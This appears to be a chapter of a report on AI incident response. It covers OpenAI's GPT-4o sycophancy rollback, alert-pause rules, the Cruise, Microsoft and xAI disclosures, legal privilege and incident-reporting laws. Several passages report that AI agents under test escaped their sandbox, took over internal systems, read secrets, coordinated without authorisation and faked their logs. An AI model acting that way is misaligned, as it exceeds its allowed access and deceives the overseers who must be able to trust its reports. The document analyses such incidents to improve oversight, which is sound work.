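The good scores were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test again measured what users liked. A flattering model would do well on both, so the scores couldn't distinguish a better model from a more flattering one, though the experts' impressions could. Willison (2025) considered it OpenAI's biggest mistake to trust its tests over these impressions. The decision is also a clear example of measured work crowding out work that nobody can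 measure.

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal test results. Employees also told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people who tried the new version were more likely to come back to it daily, which was an important measure of success for the product team.

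OpenAI published two postmortems within a few days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the experts. The second, published on 2 May, disclosed their warning and described the release as "the wrong call". The company promised to test for sycophancy, to try some updates on volunteers first, and to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches on the basis of qualitative signals, such as an expert's sense that something was wrong, even when the A/B results looked good.

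The withdrawal was only a partial remedy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a version from late March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too flattering. The company didn't want to lose that version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

### Pausing unless the alert is false

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced a similar reversal for alerts about its agents. Its monitors are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can prove within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The company is also building a system to shut down a test automatically if nobody responds.

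On 19 July, responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. If they had followed the rule, the agents would have had about five hours less to read stored secrets.

The rule is less certain to have changed the decision of 27 June, because that largely depends on what counts as a false positive. The responders had traced the traffic to a hacking test, and someone in a hurry could call such an alert a false positive for that reason alone. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to define a false positive as an alert about behaviour that the test's designers had intended. The company is working on a list of behaviours that staff must escalate. One of them, unauthorised coordination between agents, would have covered what the responders saw that day.

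In September 2026 OpenAI also shelved a whole model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. This is a real change from the time of the GPT-4o release, when OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress and not to block launches. But Astra failed tests, whereas GPT-4o had passed them and only felt wrong to some experts. The decision to shelve Astra therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would now stop a launch because of an unease that nobody can measure.

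### What false alarms cost

Suppose a company gets 100 serious alerts a month, of which two are real. Responders clear 80 of the 98 false ones within half an hour and pause the activity behind the other 18 and the two real ones. If a pause costs $50,000 in idle computers and lost working time, the false alarms cost $900,000 a month, or $450,000 for each real incident. That is worth paying to prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but not if most real incidents would have done little damage. These numbers are invented, and a company can find its own only by recording how its alerts turn out.

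Such a rule makes most sense when a pause causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, such as stopping a test for a few hours, and the possible harm is serious and hard to reverse. Withholding a model for months is much more disruptive, so it is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence first.

The rule also gives research teams a reason to keep good logs and accurate monitors, because a team now loses working time whenever responders can't explain an alert. When the worried person had to prove danger, a team lost nothing if its logs were too poor to explain one. But teams now also have a reason to press responders to declare alerts false, or to get alerts classified as less serious from the start.

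### Whether the default survives a deadline

NASA's history is discouraging because the agency already had rules that put the burden of proof on the project. In July 1985, after discovering that a main seal had failed, it placed a formal constraint on further shuttle launches. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row before the Challenger accident. The senior officials who approved the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

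After Challenger, NASA created an "out-of-family" category for problems beyond its previous experience, so that they would get more attention. Contractors at first put the foam strike on Columbia in this category. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recounts that NASA's procedures then required a special team with defined powers, but managers never gave the engineers that status and soon began comparing the strike with earlier, harmless ones. The rules also required Ham's management team to meet every day, but it met only five times in 16 days. NASA was under pressure to finish a section of the International Space Station by February 2004 and had no slack in its schedule.

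Yet NASA did sometimes ground the shuttle, in some cases for months, over problems such as faulty wiring, where everyone could see how the fault might destroy the vehicle. It stuck to the default only when engineers could explain the danger. This is a bad sign for OpenAI's 30-minute rule, which matters most for alerts that nobody can explain.

In October 2025, six months after the flattering update, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over what he called the greatest competitive pressure the company had ever seen. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one of the goals was to increase daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Such a goal makes it hard for OpenAI to keep its promise to put testers' impressions above usage figures, though it doesn't show that the company broke that promise.

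The planned automatic shutdown may stay in force longer than a rule that depends on people, because a test will stop if everyone is too busy to respond. But responders will still be able to dismiss an alert, and someone will have to approve the restart. Mulloy was able to waive the launch constraint six times partly because the officials above him never heard about it. OpenAI could make such waivers harder by reporting every dismissed alert to someone who isn't responsible for the release date.

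That person would also have to be willing to object. Kroll and colleagues want AI developers to give "curmudgeons", people who habitually find fault with plans, a recognised place and a reason to speak up. NASA's safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam strike but raised no challenges of their own. When a colleague asked the agency's most senior safety official about getting pictures of Columbia's wing, he left the decision to the shuttle programme's managers.

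## Explaining an incident to the public, and the part lawyers play

Once people outside an organisation learn of an incident, they want to know the cause within hours. Reporters have to publish that day. Customers have to decide whether to keep using the product, investors whether to sell their shares, and regulators whether to step in. If the organisation stays silent, all of them will rely on someone else's explanation. The organisation therefore tends to publish the best explanation it has, long before its engineers could have finished a diagnosis.

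This does more harm because organisations are reluctant to replace a first account that turns out to be wrong. A correction is embarrassing and brings the incident back into the news, while an error that nobody notices does the organisation no harm. Suppose that correcting a statement would cost a company $1 million in lost trust, and that getting caught with an uncorrected one would cost $5 million. The company can then expect to save money by keeping quiet whenever the chance of getting caught is below 20%, but its customers go on making decisions based on the error.

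### Cruise: a true correction and a false sentence

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her and stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres), dragging her underneath. Cruise later explained that the taxi had classified the collision as a side impact instead of a frontal one.

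Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told officials and the press. The firm's lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator in January.

The first news stories blamed the taxi and did not mention the other driver, partly because the fire department's news release did not either. Within minutes of the accident, Cruise had a 14-second video showing that the other car had hit the pedestrian first. Executives felt "under siege" and concentrated on correcting the story. Just after midnight, communications staff drafted a statement for reporters that the taxi "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The video ended before the taxi dragged the pedestrian, so the staff did not know that this was misleading.

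At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues that the taxi seemed to have moved again with the pedestrian underneath. By 6:45 senior leaders were discussing whether to amend the company's public statement. One person recalled them concluding that "we would lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement". Staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line well into the afternoon, and several outlets published it. When a Forbes reporter asked on 5 October whether the taxi had dragged the woman, Cruise chose not to respond. Forbes ran the story the next day. Cruise did not drop the line from its script until 13 October.

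The head of communications reasoned that Cruise owed the press nothing and was giving regulators all the facts, but several regulators did not get them on 3 October. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the company briefed officials that day. Notes from a preparatory meeting show that a company lawyer considered the dragging the "biggest issue", and the team agreed on an answer in case the federal road-safety agency asked about it. Otherwise they would play the full video without commenting on it. But the presenter's internet connection kept failing, and nobody from Cruise told the regulators what they had missed.

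Cruise sent the federal agency the full video that afternoon, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which had a similar meeting, waited ten days for it. The company's first two written reports to the federal agency also left out the dragging.

Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders were "fixated" on correcting the media account. They told everyone about the other driver, which was true and important, but omitted what their own car had done next. They handled the safety problem with the same haste. On 3 October engineers and safety staff asked whether Cruise should ground its fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided the data did not justify grounding the fleet, and Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event.

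The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to deceive regulators. They had not interviewed the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, also points out that the law firm's clients included GM, and that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not describe GM's. Readers therefore learn very little about what GM, Cruise's owner, knew or advised.

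The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, saying the company had not told it about the dragging. In December Cruise cut its workforce by 24%, and eleven employees directly or indirectly involved in the briefings also left. Smart Cities Dive reported that the Justice Department and the SEC had opened investigations. Cruise paid California's utilities commission $112,500, after first offering $75,000, and paid the federal road-safety agency $1.5 million. In November 2024 it agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. That admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's gentler conclusion, although a company may admit more in a settlement than prosecutors could prove about any one person.

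Keeping quiet was unlikely to benefit even Cruise. One of its engineers had noted on the first morning that anyone who compared the early video with footage on social media could work out that the taxi had moved.

### Microsoft: a cause without evidence

Microsoft's error was much harder for outsiders to detect. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They used a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to forge the digital passes that its email service accepts as proof of identity. Microsoft had to find out how the hackers had got the key.

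According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, Microsoft began by considering an unusually wide range of explanations. Its 46 hypotheses included theft by an insider when the key was made and an attack with a quantum computer. Teams tried to prove how the theft had happened, and to show that the same method would no longer work and that Microsoft would now detect it.

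On 6 September Microsoft published what it called the results of its major technical investigations. It wrote that a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and that the crash dump, a snapshot of the program's memory, wrongly contained the key. Staff had then moved the dump to a less protected network, which the hackers could reach through an engineer's account. Microsoft acknowledged that it had no logs of the theft and called this route "the most probable mechanism".

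The qualification covered only the claim that the hackers had stolen the key from the dump, so a reader would have taken it as fact that the dump contained the key. But Microsoft had never found a dump with the key in it. It had only theorised that such a sequence of events was technically possible.

Microsoft realised this soon after publication and told the Board in November. It did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about a correction and was finishing its review. Even then, Microsoft kept a broader version of the theory as its "leading hypothesis".

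Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board rejected this because a company that doesn't know how thieves got in also doesn't know whether they could get in again. Microsoft's view had some merit, since the correction did not change who had been affected or for how long, but customers who believed that Microsoft had found the cause lacked a fact they needed to judge their own risk. Only Microsoft had the evidence that could expose the mistake, so it was unlikely to be caught until the Board began asking questions.

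Early guesses can also mislead other investigators. On Microsoft's initial advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre suspected that the hackers were stealing passes from phones and other devices. It spent the first two days of its investigation collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could, which didn't help. But waiting for certainty is not a good alternative. Until Microsoft knew more, it was also reluctant to share data with the US cybersecurity agency, which was trying to reconstruct the same attack.

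### xAI: quick explanations for Grok

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites a user who had asked about a baseball player's salary. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many of them were deleted.

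xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before giving a cause late on 15 May. Someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the change had circumvented its code review and that it would add further checks.

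This is a believable immediate cause, since such an instruction could easily produce such replies. But xAI did not name the person responsible, and it did not explain the motive or how anyone could get around the review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. xAI called its investigation "thorough" less than two days after the change, but without these facts nobody outside the company could judge whether the new checks would work. xAI's most useful step, as IT-Online reported, was to start publishing Grok's prompts, because outsiders could then check part of any later explanation.

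On 8 July Grok praised Hitler in replies on X. Four days later xAI apologised and traced the behaviour to a software update that had been live for 16 hours. The update had brought back old instructions, including not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI said it had experimented with the wording to find the lines responsible, which is real diagnostic work and more than it had described in May.

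xAI also said that the problem was independent of the underlying language model. The evidence it gave doesn't establish this. Telling a chatbot to be blunt and match a user's tone is a long way from telling it to praise Hitler, and a differently trained model might have refused. The company did not explain why its own model went so far, or whether the checks it had promised in May applied to the July update. Both times it named a change that it could reverse, and it left open why the change had got through and why the model had reacted so strongly.

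### What legal privilege protects

When the Cyber Safety Review Board asked Microsoft in writing about its plans to correct the September post, the company replied that describing its deliberations would disclose privileged information. In US law, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to give or obtain legal advice, which an opponent in court cannot demand to see. It also covers communications with outside experts whom lawyers need to advise their client. A related rule, work-product immunity, covers documents that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit. Neither rule makes the underlying facts secret, so privilege would not have stopped Microsoft from announcing that it had found no such dump.

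Companies that suspect a break-in therefore often call a lawyer first, and the lawyer brings in the technical investigators. CrowdStrike's experts assisted OpenAI's lawyers after the Hugging Face incident. But the protection is uncertain, because an investigation usually serves engineers as well as lawyers, and a judge has to decide which purpose was the main one.

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) traces much of the current caution to a 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One, which had lost the data of 100 million customers. The bank's law firm had directed the security company Mandiant to investigate, and Mandiant wrote a full report with a timeline, the defences that had failed and the recommended repairs. When customers sued, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over the report because the bank had not shown that it would have been different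 without the prospect of a lawsuit. The court also noted that technical and management staff had received the report, and that Mandiant had already been under contract to the bank.

These all make a report more useful. Engineers need to read it, and investigators who already know the company's systems can work faster. The ruling gave lawyers a reason to keep reports from engineers and to avoid using those investigators.

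### Investigations that leave no report

To find out how lawyers had responded, Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, technical investigators, insurers, regulators and others. Each lasted 30 to 60 minutes. Participants were uneasy about recording, so one researcher took notes while another was present, and the team sent everyone a summary to check. The team also coded the lawyers' answers to 24 questions.

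None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to document "all the screw ups". When investigators did write one, lawyers usually helped shape the text, and one lawyer's guidelines were "no adjectives, no adverbs".

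Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. One described the danger of a report that recommends nine improvements when the client makes only three. If one of the other six would have stopped the next attack, customers could tell a court that the company had known what to do. Some lawyers passed the advice on orally instead, but investigators compared this to a game of "telephone", in which the message changes as people repeat it. One investigator pointed out that nobody can read out 7,000 internet addresses that a client needs to block.

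The missing reports also make later incidents harder to prevent. A security team that wants money for repairs has no document to show its managers, and after a few staff changes nobody may remember what the investigators advised. Lawyers were more willing to allow a report when the company's defences had been good, so the incidents that others could learn most from are the least documented. Several insurers wanted the findings so they could work out which defences reduce losses, but they rarely received them.

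Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews like these can't show how common a practice is across all companies or prove what causes it. Their interviews also left out in-house lawyers and did not measure whether firms without reports suffered more break-ins afterwards. The evidence that lawyers restrict written findings is still strong, because the lawyers described doing it and the investigators confirmed it. Schwarcz and colleagues add that most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit. Many companies therefore give up a useful report to protect themselves against a lawsuit that is never filed.

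They propose separating learning from liability through a new legal privilege. It would cover work done in response to a breach, including messages among a company's own technical staff, whether or not a lawyer took part. Companies could share the material with insurers, regulators or business partners without losing the protection. In return, they would have to publish standardised facts about the breach that regulators and people suing them could use. The privilege would not cover security work done before a breach, because the interviews gave little sign that fear of lawsuits was distorting that work.

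The bargain depends on the list of facts, because if the list were too short, companies would gain secrecy and disclose little in return. Schwarcz and colleagues designed the list for break-ins, so AI developers would need a different one, covering the route the model took, its instructions and its relevant training.

### The case for privilege

Defenders of privilege argue that people speak more frankly when their words can't be used against their company. One lawyer in the study warned that a candid assessment of a client's security, which the client needs in order to improve, could become "a roadmap for plaintiffs". Brown, Toledano and Sainati (2024), who write from the perspective of companies that suffer attacks, argue that growing litigation and oversight are straining the privilege and exposing victims to more risk. Their main example is the SEC's attempt to obtain information from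 Covington & Burling, a law firm that had suffered a cyberattack.

The argument about frankness is persuasive here, as it is for blameless postmortems. Schwarcz and colleagues accept it, since they themselves propose a legal privilege.

But the existing privilege belongs to the company, not the employee, and the company can give it up. Every page of Quinn Emanuel's report on Cruise is headed "Privileged and Confidential", yet Cruise published it, including the names and private messages of several employees. Staff who speak frankly to their employer's lawyers are therefore protected only as long as the employer chooses. The need for frank conversations also doesn't justify leaving the findings unwritten, because a company can keep an engineer's confession confidential and still record which safeguard failed.

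### What a provisional account looks like

Cruise could have corrected the false headlines without saying anything it would later have to take back. Just after midnight, it could have announced that another car had hit the pedestrian first, that its taxi had then hit her, and that staff had not yet seen a recording of what happened next. By breakfast, it could have added that the taxi had dragged her.

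A good provisional account separates what investigators have observed from what they infer and what they don't know. Microsoft could have written that the hackers had used a key from 2016 and that it had revoked the key. It could have presented the crash dump as one possibility, noted that it had found no dump containing the key, and warned customers that the hackers' way in might still be open. Labelling a whole statement "preliminary" is less helpful, because readers can't tell which parts may change.

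The account should also make revision easy. It can give a date for the next update and describe the evidence that would settle an open question. When investigators change their minds, they can leave the old wording visible and explain what was wrong with it. If a company has announced from the start that it will publish revisions, a correction looks less like a confession and is easier to make.

Admitting uncertainty has its own risks. Journalists may treat "we don't know yet" as evasion, and a company can use it to put off an explanation for years. Customers also need practical advice before the cause is known. These are good reasons to set dates for updates and tell people what to do in the meantime, but they don't justify inventing a cause.

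Someone also has to remain responsible for the public account after the initial response. On the evening of 3 October, less than a day after the accident, Cruise's leaders disbanded the emergency group handling it. Some employees suggested that a smaller team keep meeting, and the chief legal officer supported the idea, but nobody set one up. The false line about the "complete stop" stayed in the script for another ten days, until a communications employee who was about to send it to another reporter checked with a lawyer.

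## What incident reporting rules ask for, and what they reward

Cruise lost trust by misleading reporters, but it received a criminal fine for filing a false report with the federal government. An incident reporting rule requires a company to tell an authority about certain events within a set time. It raises the penalty for staying silent and lets someone outside the company react while the evidence is fresh. How well this works depends on which events count, when the reporting period begins and whether anyone has to give a cause.

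### Four sets of rules

Developers of the most capable AI models have to deal mainly with a law in California, another in New York, and two sets of European rules.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | First report due | Is a cause required? | Later reports | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No | Optional amendment | In force since January 2026 |
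| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to a state office | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No | Optional amendment | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure | Only a likely link between system and harm, but the provider must then investigate | A full report may follow an incomplete one | Original start date August 2026; the Commission proposed in 2025 to delay the high-risk rules |
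| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Companies that signed it, to the European AI Office | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Yes, a root cause analysis | Updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Commission enforcement due from August 2026 |

In California, an incident report must include four items, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025): the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a "critical safety incident", "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) lists the same four. Neither state requires the developer to give a cause, then or later. A developer that learns more "may file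 an amended report" but doesn't have to, so it can leave a wrong guess on file. California forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith, as many early guesses are.

In California, the reporting period starts when the developer discovers the critical safety incident. In New York, it starts when the developer determines that one has occurred or learns enough to support a reasonable belief that one has, which should make it harder to gain time by putting off the decision.

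In California, a large developer that fails to report can be penalised up to $1 million per violation (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The public won't see the reports, because both states exempt them from records requests. Officials will instead compile yearly anonymised summaries for lawmakers, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York.

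Article 73 of the EU AI Act has a useful rule about evidence, which is that a provider must inform the authorities before it alters a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of an incident's causes. The article covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so it would rarely apply to a general-purpose model under test.

The EU code has the most demanding requirements on causes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it, and their reports must include the chain of events, a root cause analysis and the corrective measures. Commenting on a 2025 draft of the code, Ezell and colleagues pointed out that the EU had not described how to conduct a root cause analysis or what information to base it on. Without such guidance, a developer might satisfy the requirement with the first true cause it finds.

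### Why the Hugging Face break-in was probably not reportable

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, at minimum a bodily injury. One of those three requires the harm to come from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's agents injured nobody, and no account puts the damage near $1 billion.

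The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined each condition and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

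When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The San Francisco news site Mission Local has since reported that METR found in its investigation that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets the exclusion for evaluations as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the wording better, because OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI.

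The remaining condition is catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to meet. They think a break-in with limited financial harm is too remote from mass injury or destruction. One could argue otherwise, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The agents did both, but someone would still have to show that their conduct made a disaster on that scale materially more likely.

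California's officials sided with the narrow view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI's technical report came out more than two weeks later, so he may not have known about the faked logs. The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had described the reporting system as a way to track "severe or high-risk events", and it's hard to think of an incident from 2026 that fits that description better.

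### How a definition can reward not knowing

A developer has to diagnose an incident before it knows whether it must report it, because the duty to report depends on whether the model was deceptive and what the incident implies about future disasters. Arnold and Llerena object that the law shouldn't require this information beforehand, because the purpose of a report is to produce it.

The definition also gives developers a reason not to look for incidents. A company that never checks whether its agents hid what they did can truthfully say it has discovered no critical safety incident. If it checks, it may have 15 days to tell the state that its model deceived it and made a catastrophe more likely. Large developers can also face fines in California for breaking their own published safety frameworks. A frank account of how the monitoring failed could be used as evidence that they did, so a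 careful lawyer would probably advise putting little detail in the "short and plain statement".

Companies in other industries have exploited vague or narrow definitions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries. When US rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that the defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled its cars for the same problems the regulator had identified. Some state data breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies then failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

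That last figure comes from a 2023 study by Kesari, which also found that identity-theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report breaches to the state's attorney general. Reporting duties can therefore improve behaviour, perhaps because firms take more care when they know they will have to report a breach. But the effects of stolen data eventually show up in somebody's bank statement, whereas nobody outside an AI company would notice most of what its agents do in a test.

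OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law in August. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would have addressed the missing monitors, but wouldn't by itself require developers to report what they found. OpenAI's definition of a serious incident also covers only those involving a third party. The takeover that its staff discovered on 5 July affected only OpenAI's own systems, for which it proposed stronger security.

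It is also hard to tell whether developers obey the law as it stands. If California receives no reports, it can't easily tell whether there were no incidents or developers failed to report them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as an attempt to trust companies to manage their risks while giving the state the means to check. They want California to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

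### Federal bills

In August 2026 Congress had at least two bills that would create a national reporting duty. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) describes the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced. Developers of the most advanced models would have seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, which would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious ones. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would set one national standard for transparency, auditing and the reporting of potential catastrophic-risk incidents. Mission Local reported in September that the United States still had no comprehensive AI law.

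Moran's bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because it includes security breaches whether or not the model deceived anyone. The FRONTIER Act might not have covered it, if its definition of a potential catastrophe is similar to California's.

A federal law could also replace state reporting. Both states let their officials accept a report made under federal rules instead, if the federal requirements are at least substantially equivalent, so it matters which model Congress copies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warns against copying California, because SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and its enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

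### Short clocks and early guesses

If all these rules had been in force in July 2026 and had covered the takeover of Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package service, their deadlines would have run from 5 July, when responders discovered it. Reports would have been due by 8 July in New York, 10 July under the EU code, 12 July under the AI Incident Reporting Act and 20 July in California. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, so only the New York and EU deadlines would have produced a warning before the attack. California's would have expired on the day OpenAI worked out that it was responsible for the attack.

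This is a good argument for short reporting deadlines, but a report on 8 July would have relied on a theory that bore little resemblance to what OpenAI's responders eventually learned. They had already repaired Artifactory, so a short and plain statement would probably have described a software flaw that OpenAI had fixed. An official who read it would have had little reason to ask about the agents, and OpenAI would have had an explanation on file with a government, which is harder to retract than one in an internal chat.

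A longer deadline wouldn't solve this problem. Anthropic needed more than five weeks to diagnose the three faults behind Claude's poor answers in 2025, and METR thinks a full inquiry into a model's misbehaviour could take months. If the law allowed that long, the report would be useless as a warning. Hospitals have several weeks to file a single report, which is too slow for a warning and too little time for a full investigation.

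The usual answer is to split the report into stages. Wei and Heim suggest that developers notify the government soon after they discover a severe incident, so that officials can decide at once whether they need to respond, and add the results of their investigation later. Arnold and Llerena would accept a bare notice where a longer report would interfere with containment, followed by a thorough account once the incident is over or when officials ask for it.

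For this to work, the first report should leave out the cause, or at least label it as a guess. It would be more useful to report what staff saw, what they have stopped, what they don't yet understand, and whether the system involved is still running. On 8 July, the truthful answer to the last question would have been that OpenAI had resumed its cybersecurity tests with the same model the day before, which an official could recognise as worrying without knowing anything about AI.

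The later stages have to be compulsory. In California and New York the amendment is optional, so a company may never revise its first guess. The EU code is better because it requires regular updates and a final analysis, but its 60-day limit runs from the incident's "resolution". If that means the immediate problem has stopped, OpenAI could have considered the Artifactory incident resolved when it restarted its tests on 7 July, and analysed the wrong incident in its final report. It would be safer to treat an incident as resolved only when the developer can show that its remedy addresses the cause. Some cases would then stay open for a long time, but a company can report every four weeks that it still doesn't know the cause.

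### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) rewards people for reporting things they can't explain. It dates from 1975 and has received more than two million reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others involved in flying can report any event or condition they consider unsafe, even if it caused no harm. Wei and Heim call it the gold standard for voluntary reporting.

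The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation and pays for the system, but NASA runs it. NASA doesn't regulate airlines and can't punish a pilot. Its analysts, many of them retired pilots and air traffic controllers, read the reports and can call the sender with questions before removing anything that would identify the sender. They then warn whoever can fix the problem and add the report to a database that anyone can search.

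In return, the reporter gets limited immunity. Suppose a pilot strays from the assigned altitude. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. The mistake must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must not have had another violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The pilot doesn't have to give the right cause, or any cause, to be protected, and so gains nothing by waiting for an explanation or inventing one.

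The system can't measure how often anything happens, because reporting is voluntary. A hundred reports about one runway may mean that the runway is dangerous or that its users are conscientious about reporting. NASA also can't order anyone to make a repair.

Copying the design doesn't guarantee the same results. The US railway regulator set up a similar scheme, also with NASA as the neutral recipient, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Some withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be much more willing to join, since they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Another voluntary FAA programme relies on labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

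The immunity would also give people less reason to report in AI. It protects pilots from the regulator that can take away their licence. An engineer at an AI company has no licence to lose and is more likely to worry about a manager, who isn't bound by the government's promise of leniency. To persuade that engineer to report, an AI reporting scheme would need strict confidentiality and some protection against the employer, which is a matter for whistleblower law.

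*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed such a system for the United States. Companies, researchers and members of the public would voluntarily report AI incidents and hazards to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets standards but doesn't enforce them. The form would require very little information but have room for much more, and contributors could reveal their identity only to the staff. Those who shared their own incidents would get earlier or fuller access to everyone else's. Croxton and colleagues estimated that the system would cost $10 million to $25 million a year.

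### When reports pile up

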